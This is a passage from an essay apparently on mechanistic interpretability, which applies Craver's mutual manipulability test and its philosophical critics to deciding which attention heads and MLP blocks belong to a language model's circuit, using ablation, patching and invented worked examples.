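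The alternative is that circuits are like mechanisms in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view among mechanists that people's interests help determine which phenomenon they study, but the world determines which parts are relevant to it. A physiologist interested in blood pressure will include the kidney and one interested in the sound of the heartbeat will not, but the kidney affects blood pressure whichever they study. Similarly, patching the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small changes where the name movers attend on these prompts, whoever chose the prompts.

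The comparison with biology answers the general objection, but researchers still have to show that the behaviour they chose is a distinct ability of the model. Blood pressure matters to an animal whether or not anyone measures it, whereas Wang and colleagues chose their task because it was linguistically meaningful and had a simple solution. Neither reason guarantees that their 15 templates mark out such an ability. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that the real ability is broader, and Franco and colleagues' suggest that it has at least two variants. A more accurate name for the circuit would be something like "the heads that make GPT-2 small prefer the unrepeated name in these sentences".

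In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that convention partly determines when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends. For example, the two name orders involve one mechanism if the type depends on which heads copy the name, but two if it depends on the signals those heads receive. Researchers who agree on all the measurements can still count different numbers of mechanisms, so they need to say which standard they are using.

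The objection that a circuit is an artefact is harder to answer when the circuit changes while the phenomenon stays the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches within the same word-frequency band. The searches used the same prompt form, the same score and equally common words, so a better definition of the phenomenon would not remove this variation.

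## Mutual manipulability as a test of circuit membership

Repeated searches for a circuit can return different connections for the same behaviour, so researchers need a standard of membership that doesn't depend on any one search. Deciding which of a system's parts belong to the mechanism for a given phenomenon is a general problem, which philosophers call constitutive relevance. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that retreats when something touches its head. Biologists need a way to tell the things inside the worm that contribute to the retreat, such as the sensory neuron ALML, from those that do not.

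### Craver's conditions

Craver proposed a test in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. To establish that the activity of a part X (its φ-ing) is relevant to the behaviour of a system S (its ψ-ing), it is enough to show three things:

1. X is part of S.
2. In the conditions the explanation is about, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. In the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

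An experimenter tests the second condition from the bottom up, by changing the part and measuring the whole, and the third from the top down, by changing the whole and measuring the part. If both experiments succeed, the part and the whole are mutually manipulable.

Craver required both changes to be ideal interventions, a notion he took from Woodward. Krickel defines the term in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. An intervention on X with respect to Y is ideal if X changes only because of the intervention, the intervention doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and the intervention isn't correlated with some other cause of Y. Giving patients a new drug and ordering them to rest is not an ideal intervention on the drug with respect to blood pressure, because resting might itself lower blood pressure.

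Critics object that every intervention on a whole is "fat-handed", meaning that it changes some of the parts directly. Craver and colleagues now hold that a component lies causally between the behaviour's input and its output, and they redescribe the top-down experiment accordingly. The experimenter sets up the conditions that start the behaviour, records the part's activity, and checks that the behaviour occurs.

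### When only one experiment succeeds

Craver also said that a part is irrelevant if both experiments fail. If only one succeeds, Craver and colleagues say that the part's status is indeterminate.

Other philosophers read the test more strictly. Krickel states it with "if and only if", and so do Şerban and Holm in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. On this reading, a part that fails either experiment is not a component. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that Craver used the test this way. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver excluded these changes from the mechanism based on one failed experiment, because preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent anyone from performing the task.

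The conclusion about blood flow is plausible, but the failed experiment alone does not establish it. Both kidneys belong to the mechanism that balances the body's fluids, yet removing one may not disturb that balance, because the other takes over. It is therefore safer to adopt the weaker reading, which treats a one-sided result as a reason to ask why the other experiment failed. That failure could have several explanations.

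### Three kinds of experiment

In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver (2002) distinguishes three kinds of experiment that link a part to a whole. His examples come from research on rodent navigation.

In an activation experiment, the experimenter starts the behaviour and records what the parts do. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded neurons in the hippocampus of rats in a maze and found that some fired whenever the rat entered a particular place facing a particular way. Later researchers could predict a rat's path from such recordings. But the firing and the navigation might have a common cause, in which case the firing would not help guide the rat.

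In an interference experiment, researchers disable a part and measure the behaviour. In 1996, researchers working on mice deleted a gene in one region of the hippocampus. The gene codes for a component of the NMDA receptor, a protein involved in strengthening connections between neurons. Normal mice quickly learned to swim to a platform hidden under the surface of a pool, whereas the altered mice swam at random. This makes it less likely that the receptor's activity and the learning only share a common cause, but the deletion might have harmed the cells in some unrelated way.

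The remaining kind of experiment increases a part's activity. Craver called these experiments additive in 2002, and he and Lindley Darden later called them stimulation experiments. In 1999, researchers altered adult mice to produce more of a version of the receptor that predominates in young mice. The altered mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain an improvement, so this result avoids a weakness of the gene deletion experiment. Craver and colleagues use worm experiments to present their newer account, but *Manipulationist New Mechanism* points out that they cite no actual ones from the scientific literature.

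### The same experiments on a network

Interpretability researchers do not appear to have applied Craver's test to networks by name. *Representation in large language models* (2025) comes close, citing Craver's book for the idea that an internal state plays a mechanistic role if it causally contributes to the mechanisms behind a behaviour. This corresponds to the bottom-up half of the test. The translation in this table is therefore a proposal, not an established method.

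| Experiment | In a rodent | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Delete a receptor gene and test memory | Ablate a head on a prompt that produces the behaviour, or patch in its activation from one that doesn't, and measure the logits |
| Stimulation | Add receptors and test memory | Steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, or patch in a head's activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour |
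| Activation | Put the animal in a maze and record its neurons | Change the prompt so that the behaviour occurs, and record the head |

Patching appears twice because it works in both directions. In the usual terms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them, noising replaces a normal activation with one from a prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and denoising does the reverse.

Changing a prompt also counts as an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inputs alongside activations, learned features and weights as things a researcher can intervene on. But the researcher has to choose the change. Collecting texts on which a head happens to be active is only observation, and those texts may have many other things in common.

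Neural networks also make it easy to do a fourth kind of experiment, the deprivation experiment, in which one suppresses the behaviour of the whole and records the parts. Craver mentioned these experiments in his 2007 book but set them aside because neuroscientists rarely do them. To suppress a behaviour in a language model, one only has to write a prompt that doesn't call for it.

A good stimulation experiment needs a control. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent jealousy. Strengthening or weakening the directions for two factors of jealousy, relevance and superiority, substantially shifted the models' predictions. The same interventions on a direction for weekdays had a negligible or slightly negative effect, so the shifts did not come merely from disturbing the activations.

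Some published work already meets both halves of the test, though it isn't described that way. One example, discussed in *Representation in large language models*, is research on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations carry information about the board, so they change with the moves in the input. When researchers added a vector that "flipped" one tile from the opponent's to the player's, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

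The activity that an experimenter produces should also resemble the activity that occurs naturally, a requirement that Craver and colleagues added in their newer version of the test. Overstimulating the worm's ALML neuron can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so the neuron's death reveals nothing about how the worm responds to touch. Similarly, if an attention head normally adds between 0 and 4 units of some vector to the residual stream, adding 40 units may produce effects unrelated to what the head normally does.

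### Four attention heads

In an invented example, a researcher studies how a model completes repeated sequences. On the prompt "A B C A", the logit for B is 6 higher than the logit for C. On "A B C D", where nothing repeats, the two logits are equal. The researcher measures the activity of four attention heads at the last token, defined as how much of its characteristic vector each head adds to the residual stream. The researcher then sets each head's output to zero on "A B C A" and measures the logit difference again.

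| Head | Activity on "A B C D" | Activity on "A B C A" | B's lead after ablation | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 1 | 4 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Echo head | 1 | 4 | 6 | Pass | Fail |
| Support head | 4 | 4 | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Bystander head | 4 | 4 | 6 | Fail | Fail |

All four heads are parts of the model, so they meet the first condition. The copying head also meets the other two, because the repetition raises its activity from 1 to 4 and ablating it reduces B's lead from 6 to 2. It therefore belongs to the mechanism by Craver's test. The bystander head fails both experiments, so it doesn't belong, however active it is.

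A stimulation experiment would strengthen the case for the copying head. Suppose the researcher patches the head's output on "A B C A" into "A B C D", and B's lead rises from 0 to 3. The patched activity is 4, which the head reaches on ordinary text, so the experiment also satisfies the matching requirement.

### Sterile effects

The echo head responds to repetition as strongly as the copying head does, but the model completes the sequence just as well without the echo head. Craver calls this kind of activity a sterile effect. Like the changes in blood flow, it varies with the phenomenon but does nothing to bring it about.

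Sterile effects should be common in transformers, because every head and MLP block reads from a shared stream. Once an earlier head has written to the stream that a token is a repeat, any later head may respond to that information, whether or not its own output helps with copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* also cites evidence that systems can contain information they don't use. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

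Probing, which means training a separate classifier to predict some property from a network's activations, can't distinguish the echo head from the copying head, because repetition would be equally easy to decode from both. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. One might work out the word from the ripples with good enough equipment, but the pond doesn't use that information. The echo head might be a good place to monitor whether the model has detected a repeat, but steering it would not change what the model copies.

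The echo head's result could have two other explanations. Another head might compensate when the echo head is removed, as one kidney does when the other is lost. Or the echo head might affect something that B's lead over C does not measure, such as the probabilities of all the other words. A researcher should check both before calling the head sterile.

### Background conditions

The support head shows the opposite result. Ablating it damages the copying, but its activity is the same whether or not anything repeats. It may be a background condition, something that nearly every behaviour needs. A mouse can't find the hidden platform if its heart stops, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism of spatial memory. In a transformer, the clearest background conditions are the embedding matrix, which supplies the initial vector for each token, and the normalization step, which keeps the stream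 at a scale that later layers can use.

But a part that stays the same can still be a component. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and adjusting the bracket can't drive the bicycle forward, but they count it as part of the mechanism because the spindle couldn't turn without it. They conclude that the test will miss some components of every mechanism, since all mechanisms rely on fairly stable structures.

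One way to decide whether the support head belongs to the circuit is to measure how ablating it affects other behaviours. If ablation also ruins the model's arithmetic and translation, the head is probably a background condition. If it impairs only the model's handling of repeated sequences, the head is more like the bracket. Craver's three conditions don't include this comparison, but interpretability researchers can make it easily.

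The top-down experiment also needs controls, because changing the words of a prompt can change a part's activity whether or not the behaviour changes. The prompts "A B C A" and "A B C D" end in different tokens, so their embeddings at the last position differ before any head has acted. A change in activity is informative only if it accompanies the change in behaviour across many pairs of prompts. The researcher should also change the words while keeping the behaviour the same, and check that the part's activity changes less.

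### What circuit-discovery algorithms test

A large model has too many parts to test by hand, so researchers use algorithms to search for circuits. Most of these algorithms select parts by their effect on the output, which makes them bottom-up tests. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that researchers often require that ablating each part of a circuit directly affect the output.

ACDC, the method used to find the 75 copying circuits, patches connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output. This takes a lot of compute in large models, because every patch requires running the network again.

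Attribution patching estimates the same effects much faster. Let a be a part's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrast prompt, and M the measure of behaviour, such as B's lead. The estimated effect of patching is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where the second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which M changes as the activation changes. The gradients for all the parts can be computed together in a single backward pass through the network.

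The estimate fails when the effect isn't proportional to the change. Suppose M rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 2 and then stays level. If a is 4 and a′ is 1, patching would lower M by 1, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the line between the two inputs. If a falls steadily from 4 to 1 along this line, the gradient is 0 for two-thirds of the way and 1 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in a, −3, gives −1, which matches the effect of patching.

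The formula shows that attribution patching contains a trace of the top-down experiment, since a′ − a is how much the part changes when the prompt does. But the algorithm reports only the product. For the four invented heads, B's lead falls by 1 for each unit of activity that the copying head or the support head loses, and doesn't depend on the other two. The scores are:

| Head | Change in activity | Gradient | Score |
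|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Echo head | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Support head | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bystander head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search correctly picks out the copying head, but it gives the same score to a sterile effect, a possible background condition and an irrelevant head. Recording the change in activity separately would distinguish them with little extra computation, because the algorithm already computes that change.

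Newer methods still focus on output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares two ways of training a method to rank parts. One intervenes on the parts outside the top group and rewards the method if the original behaviour persists. The other intervenes on the top group and rewards the method if the behaviour switches to that of a second prompt. Each does better when the evaluation uses the same kind of intervention as the training. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of bottom-up experiment, even without a top-down one.

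In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) give the best evidence that passing a bottom-up test is not enough. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. They defined the task's circuit as the heads and blocks that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition.

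On average, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With a different attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads gave most of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Addition was an exception. Ablating the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

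Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks may do general work, such as converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. That would make them background conditions for any particular task. Li and Subramani also consider that a block may contain different features for different tasks, in which case the block is too large a unit of analysis. Circuits of individual neurons give this some support, because ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating other tasks' circuits. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

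The shared blocks could have scored highly only if their activations changed between the original and contrast prompts. They therefore pass a crude version of the top-down experiment as well as the bottom-up one, presumably because they process whatever words they receive. A stricter version would use control prompts. For example, to test whether a block belongs to the mechanism for addition, a researcher could change the numbers in some prompts and only the surrounding words in others. If the block's output changed equally in both cases, there would be little reason to assign it to the addition mechanism in particular.

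### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The result of a bottom-up experiment also depends on what replaces the part's normal activation. The replacement can be zero, an average over many texts, or a resampled value from another prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this choice may change which circuit a search recovers.

The support head's activity is always 4. Setting it to zero reduces B's lead from 6 to 2, but replacing it with its average or its value from "A B C D", both of which are also 4, changes nothing. A researcher who uses zero ablation would therefore include the head in the circuit, and one who uses either alternative would leave it out. Both measurements are correct, but zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, while the alternatives remove only what varies between inputs.

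This explanation probably doesn't cover Li and Subramani's shared blocks. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. If the blocks had only added a constant vector, mean ablation would have preserved it.

All three methods are in one respect closer to an ideal intervention than any method in neuroscience. Software can set one head's output to an exact value, changing only the later computations that depend on it, whereas deleting a gene may unintentionally damage a cell in other ways. If the variable of interest is the head's whole output, each kind of ablation is nearly ideal.

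Researchers usually care about something narrower, such as the head's signal that a token is a repeat, but ablating the head can also affect the behaviour by other routes, such as normalization. Suppose two heads add perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, so that the stream has length 5. Normalization divides by this length, which shrinks the first head's vector to length 0.6. If the researcher sets the second head's output to zero to test it, the first head's vector has length 1 after normalization, so the experiment also strengthens the first head's contribution by two-thirds.

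Averaging a head's outputs can give a value that the head never produces. For example, a head that adds 3 units of a vector on half of all texts and −3 on the rest has an average of 0. Resampling always uses a value that the head has produced, but that value may not fit its surroundings, as when an output about Italy is inserted into a residual stream that is otherwise about France. Resampling is the closest of the three methods to an ideal intervention for testing the effect of a particular difference between two prompts.

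The mismatch between a resampled value and its surroundings seems to matter little in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measured how often a successful intervention worked only because it pushed later parts of the model outside their normal range. For ordinary patching and several related methods, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence for patching, but not for zero ablation or steering with unusually large vectors.

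## Objections to mutual manipulability and the accounts that compete with it

Patching an attention head comes close to an ideal intervention on a part, but the top-down half of Craver's test requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon. Several philosophers argue that such an intervention is impossible in any system.

### The fat-handedness objection

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), use the example of the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when something touches them. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument runs as follows:

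1. The potassium release passes Craver's test only if some ideal intervention on the folding changes the release.
2. An ideal intervention on the folding may change the release only by way of the folding.
3. The folding consists in what the cells and other parts do, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes.
4. A whole and its parts don't cause each other, so whatever changes both the folding and the release must reach them by separate routes.
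5. Such an intervention is not ideal.

An intervention that affects a variable by more than one route is called fat-handed. Touching the leaf is fat-handed, and the argument implies that so is every intervention on a phenomenon that also changes its components. According to Baumgartner and Casini, if a part must pass Craver's test to be a component, then no mechanism has any components, which is absurd, and if passing is only sufficient, the test never identifies one.

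Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), presents the problem as a tension between Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the arguments that wholes and parts can't cause each other. Bert Leuridan had already proposed giving up those arguments in 2012. On Woodward's theory, if manipulating the folding changes the ions and manipulating the ions changes the folding, each causes the other. Constitutive relevance would then be a two-way kind of causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that this removes the contradiction. But it also means that a whole and its part cause each other instantly, in a loop, while occupying the same place, and most new mechanists reject that.

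*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, replies that the critique must be flawed because scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time. This doesn't answer the critics, who don't deny that the experiments work. As Kistler (2025) points out in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, the dispute is about how to interpret the experiments.

### Living with fat hands

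One response is to relax the definition of an intervention, as Woodward later did, so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts on which the whole depends non-causally. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that this again makes wholes and parts causes of each other, unless the theory also requires that a cause can be changed before its effect changes. With that requirement the theory is consistent, but the experiments no longer support a claim of constitution. For example, if touching a leaf changes both the folding and the cells, the touch alone explains why they change together.

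Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for a further pattern. If every cause of the folding that researchers find also changes something in the cells, constitution explains why nobody can find an exception. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), turned this idea into a definition, the No De-Coupling theory. On this theory, an activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of activities that meets four conditions:

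- **Parthood:** The activities are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- **Coupling:** Every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** Coupling would fail if any member were left out.
- **No de-coupling:** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables researchers add.

No single experiment can establish the last condition. Researchers must repeatedly try to change the phenomenon without changing any member of the set, and infer constitution if they keep failing. Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way. Şerban and Holm note that the theory's own proponents leave a big practical question open.

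Krickel also objects to Baumgartner and Gebharter's version, using the example of someone who smashes a moving car with a huge hammer. The blow stops the car and breaks the windshield, but the windshield isn't part of the mechanism that moves the car. Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion applies to whole sets of parts, so it can't exclude the windshield from a set that also contains the engine and wheels. The minimality condition seems to solve this problem, because coupling would still hold if the windshield were left out of the set.

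Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel later proposed in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that one experiment can be enough to establish constitution if the intervention directly changes at most one activity at each lower level and the phenomenon changes at the same moment. Kistler replies that this criterion fails for mechanisms whose activities form chains or run in parallel. The criterion also fits neural networks badly. Patching changes exactly one head, but the logits change later in the computation, so on this account the head causes the change in the logits and does not constitute it.

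### Overwriting the logits

The philosophers in this debate argue from examples involving plants, worms, mice and bicycles. Applying their accounts to a forward pass (one run of a network from prompt to logits) goes beyond what they claim.

Overwriting the logits is a good test of the No De-Coupling theory. Software can do this after the last layer, for instance to ban a word. Suppose that on "A B C A" the logit for B is 6 higher than the logit for C, and the software lowers B's logit by 10. B no longer has the highest logit, but no head has changed. Whether this breaks the coupling depends on what the phenomenon is.

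If the phenomenon is B's lead, the coupling between the lead and the heads is broken. Adding the two logits to the set would restore the coupling but make the heads superfluous, because B's lead can change only if one of those logits changes. The minimality condition would then remove the heads and leave only the logits, which explain nothing about how the model copies.

If the phenomenon is the whole process that leads from the repeated A to the higher logit, overwriting the logits changes only its last stage. The heads' activities are earlier stages, so they count as components. But this follows from how the phenomenon was described, without using the theory.

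The phenomenon might instead be the model's lasting ability to complete repeated sequences. Overwriting the logits on one run leaves this ability intact, and only a change to the weights can alter it. If changing a single weight can alter the ability, that weight has to be in the set, because changing it would otherwise break the coupling. The set therefore probably includes weights throughout the network, such as those in the matrix that produces the logits.

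Interpretability researchers usually measure a difference between logits, and for that phenomenon the theory excludes every attention head. The theory is better suited to cases like the mimosa, where the phenomenon and its parts occur in the same place at the same time.

### Dividing the phenomenon into stages

Krickel's own solution is to divide the phenomenon into stages. On this account, a part's activity is constitutively relevant if it is a spatial part of the phenomenon, some stage of the phenomenon causes it, and it causes some stage of the phenomenon. The stages and the part's activity can occur at different times, so a stage can cause the activity or be caused by it without any whole causing its own part.

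For example, where an experimenter puts a mouse into the pool with the hidden platform affects what its hippocampus does a little later, and that activity affects when the mouse finds the platform. The hippocampus is therefore part of the mechanism. A normal stomach isn't, because it neither responds to the search nor affects it. Krickel accepts that if one mouse's stomach growled whenever the mouse moved quickly, and the growling affected its movements, the stomach would be relevant to that mouse's movement.

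This account works well when a model generates several tokens. Suppose that after "A B C A" the model outputs B and then C. Outputting B is an early stage of copying the passage. If the model had output D instead, the induction head would have had no earlier D to match on the next run. Patching the head on that run would change whether the model outputs C, so the head is relevant to copying the passage.

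In a single forward pass, the only obvious stages of the whole model's behaviour are receiving the prompt and producing the logits. Krickel's conditions therefore require that the prompt affect the head and that the head affect the logits.

### Causal betweenness

Harinen had already presented a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014), concluding that an important subset of the relations between levels in a mechanism is causal. As Krickel describes this view, a phenomenon is often a relation between an input and an output, in which the input causes changes in the mechanism and the mechanism causes the output.

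Craver and colleagues developed the idea in 2021. Their test, matched interlevel experiments, restates the interference, stimulation and activation experiments in terms of an input and an output, and adds a matching condition. Together, these results are enough to establish that a part's activity is constitutively relevant:

- When the input occurs but the experimenter inhibits the activity, the output changes or doesn't occur.
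- When the experimenter stimulates the activity, the output occurs.
- When the input occurs and the output follows, the activity occurs too.
- The activity is of the same kind in all the experiments, and its strength falls in overlapping ranges.

Experimenters can intervene on the input to a phenomenon instead of on the phenomenon as a whole. Tapping a worm's head, for example, can be an ideal intervention in the ordinary sense.

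Craver and colleagues distinguish this test from constitutive relevance itself, which they take to be causal betweenness. An activity lies causally between an input and an output if the input helps produce the activity and the activity helps produce the output. The experiments are evidence of betweenness, but an activity can lie between the input and output even if the experiments fail to show it.

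The requirement of production matters because a step in a process can make the outcome less likely. In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness in terms of probabilities. Roughly, the middle event had to make the outcome more likely than the first event did. Wesley Salmon objected that an outcome can come about through an event that made it less likely, as when a ball goes into the goal off the referee's head. Similarly, GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads lie between the prompt and the output even though they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

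Causal betweenness also fits top-down experiments on networks better than Craver's original wording does. A researcher who changes the prompt "A B C D" to "A B C A" changes the model's input but not how the model responds to prompts, which new weights would change. Baumgartner and Casini make the same point about the worm. If the phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements, tapping the worm doesn't change it, though rewiring the worm's brain would.

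### How much a head has to contribute

Betweenness is easy to satisfy in a transformer, because every head reads from a stream that depends on the prompt and adds to a stream that leads to the logits. There are a few exceptions, such as a last-layer head's output at earlier positions, which can't affect the next token because no later head can move it to the final position. But even a vector that later weights map to zero can slightly affect the logits through normalization. If betweenness were enough, practically all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would belong to the indirect object identification circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues included 26.

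Membership therefore has to depend on how much a head contributes. Craver and colleagues suggest a way to measure this when they describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation, in which a cause has some or all of its effect through an intermediate variable. Let x be the prompt that produces the behaviour, x′ a contrast prompt, and M the measure of behaviour, such as B's lead. Let M(x′, h ← x) be the result of running the model on x′ with head h's output patched in from x. The share of the effect that passes through the head is then

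share(h) = [M(x′, h ← x) − M(x′)] / [M(x) − M(x′)]

Suppose B's lead is 6 on "A B C A" and 0 on "A B C D". If patching one head's output from the first prompt into the second raises the lead to 3, that head's share is 50%. Like the score in attribution patching, the share is zero for a sterile effect. It is also zero for any part whose output is the same on both prompts, so it misses stable components.

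The share also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose two heads in the same layer raise B's lead only when both are active. Patching either head's output on "A B C A" into "A B C D" has no effect, so each head has a share of zero. But patching either head's output on "A B C D" into "A B C A" removes the whole lead, which suggests a share of 100%. Researchers should therefore measure the share in both directions.

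The idea of betweenness does not determine how large a share of the effect a component must have to count as part of the mechanism. This matters little if five attention heads have shares near 20% and the rest are near zero, because any sensible threshold picks out the same five. But if each of 144 heads has a share of about 0.7%, every threshold is arbitrary, and calling a handful of heads the mechanism would be misleading. Whether a network has a definite set of components for a behaviour therefore depends on how concentrated the effects are, which researchers can only find out by measuring them.

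### The 2025 critique

Baumgartner and Casini object that the 2021 proposal gives up a main aim of Craver's original test, separating components from everything else. Passing the new test shows that something is a component, but something that fails may still be one, so the test can't exclude the changes in blood flow that accompany thinking. A measured share partly answers this objection, because a share near zero in both directions is evidence against something being a component, though not proof.

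They also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. In that case the test is too demanding, because one bottom-up and one top-down experiment would establish the path, making the matching condition unnecessary.

It might instead mean that the input can actually affect the output through the part, which is a stronger claim. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth. If the drug can't lower testosterone below that threshold, there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth, but the drug never affects hair growth along it.

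Baumgartner and Casini show that on this stronger reading, a part can pass the test without being a component. Their example is an abstract system whose behaviour depends on background conditions. One can translate it into an invented model with two heads, each either on or off. Head 2 is on whenever the text repeats, and the question is whether head 1 is a component of copying.

| Kind of text | When head 1 is on | What makes the model copy | Successful experiment |
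|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Always | Both heads together | Turning head 1 off stops the copying |
| Lists | Never, unless someone turns it on | Head 1 alone | Turning head 1 on starts the copying |
| Code | When the text repeats | Head 2 alone | Repetition turns head 1 on, and the model copies |

All three experiments succeed, and the activity matches because head 1 has only one active state. But repetition never affects copying through head 1, because repetition doesn't change head 1 in prose and lists, and the output doesn't depend on head 1 in code, where repetition does change it.

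Researchers could make this mistake by testing a head on one set of prompts and recording it on another. Baumgartner and Casini avoid it by keeping the background conditions stable, changing the input, and blocking the other routes to the output. In a network, patching does this when both prompts are of the same kind, because changing the prompt can then affect the output only through the patched head. Head 1's share of the effect is zero in both prose and code. In lists, repetition doesn't affect copying, so there is no effect for heads to share.

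Standing conditions are harder to deal with. Craver and colleagues count the bicycle's bottom bracket as a component, though pedalling doesn't affect it. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the bracket therefore isn't causally between pedalling and moving. If standing conditions count anyway, so do gravity and mild temperatures. One could count only parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues no longer require a phenomenon to belong to a whole object. In a language model, it is easy to tell which standing conditions are parts of the model, but counting only those would still make the embedding matrix a component of the mechanism for every behaviour.

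### What remains of constitution

Craver, Glennan and Povich do not appear to have published a reply. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) agrees with the critics that the 2021 proposal reduces constitution to causal mediation, and argues that experiments on the action potential require nothing more. On this view, mechanistic explanation loses nothing important, because its power comes from good methods for investigating complicated causal structures.

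Kistler objects that if relevance is only betweenness, a mechanism has no levels and consists of causal chains at some fundamental level, which may not exist. Kistler agrees that the experiments directly reveal only causal relations, but holds that these can involve variables at different levels. Kistler therefore proposes that researchers build a causal model for each suspected component, then merge the models using what they know about where and when each activity occurs.

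A similar problem arises in a transformer. An attention head lies between the prompt and the logits, and so do its attention pattern and each multiplication inside it. A list ranked by share would present the head and its attention pattern as separate contributions, although the pattern is part of the head. Merging the models is easy for heads because the architecture specifies which computations belong to which head. For a feature that several heads write together, researchers would first have to work out what its parts are.

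## Backup components and circuits that are not unique

Removing a part to measure its share of an effect can give a result close to zero even when that part produces the whole effect. This happens if another part takes over as soon as the first is removed.

### Removing one part at a time

Suppose a model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Head 1 contributes 3 of this difference, and the rest of the model contributes 1. Head 2, in a later layer, normally contributes nothing, but it contributes 3 if head 1 hasn't copied the name.

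| Heads removed | Head 1 supplies | Head 2 supplies | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Head 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that something is wrong with that conclusion, but it doesn't show how the heads work in the intact model. Head 1 may copy the name while head 2 does nothing, which philosophers of causation call preemption. Or both heads may always supply 3 while a later layer caps their total at 3, which they call overdetermination. The leads would be the same in either case, so telling them apart requires measuring what each head contributes in the intact model.

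### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found a case like this while checking whether they had missed any heads. When they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer, the backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

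McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared its direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer. The fall was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the drop that ablation would otherwise have caused.

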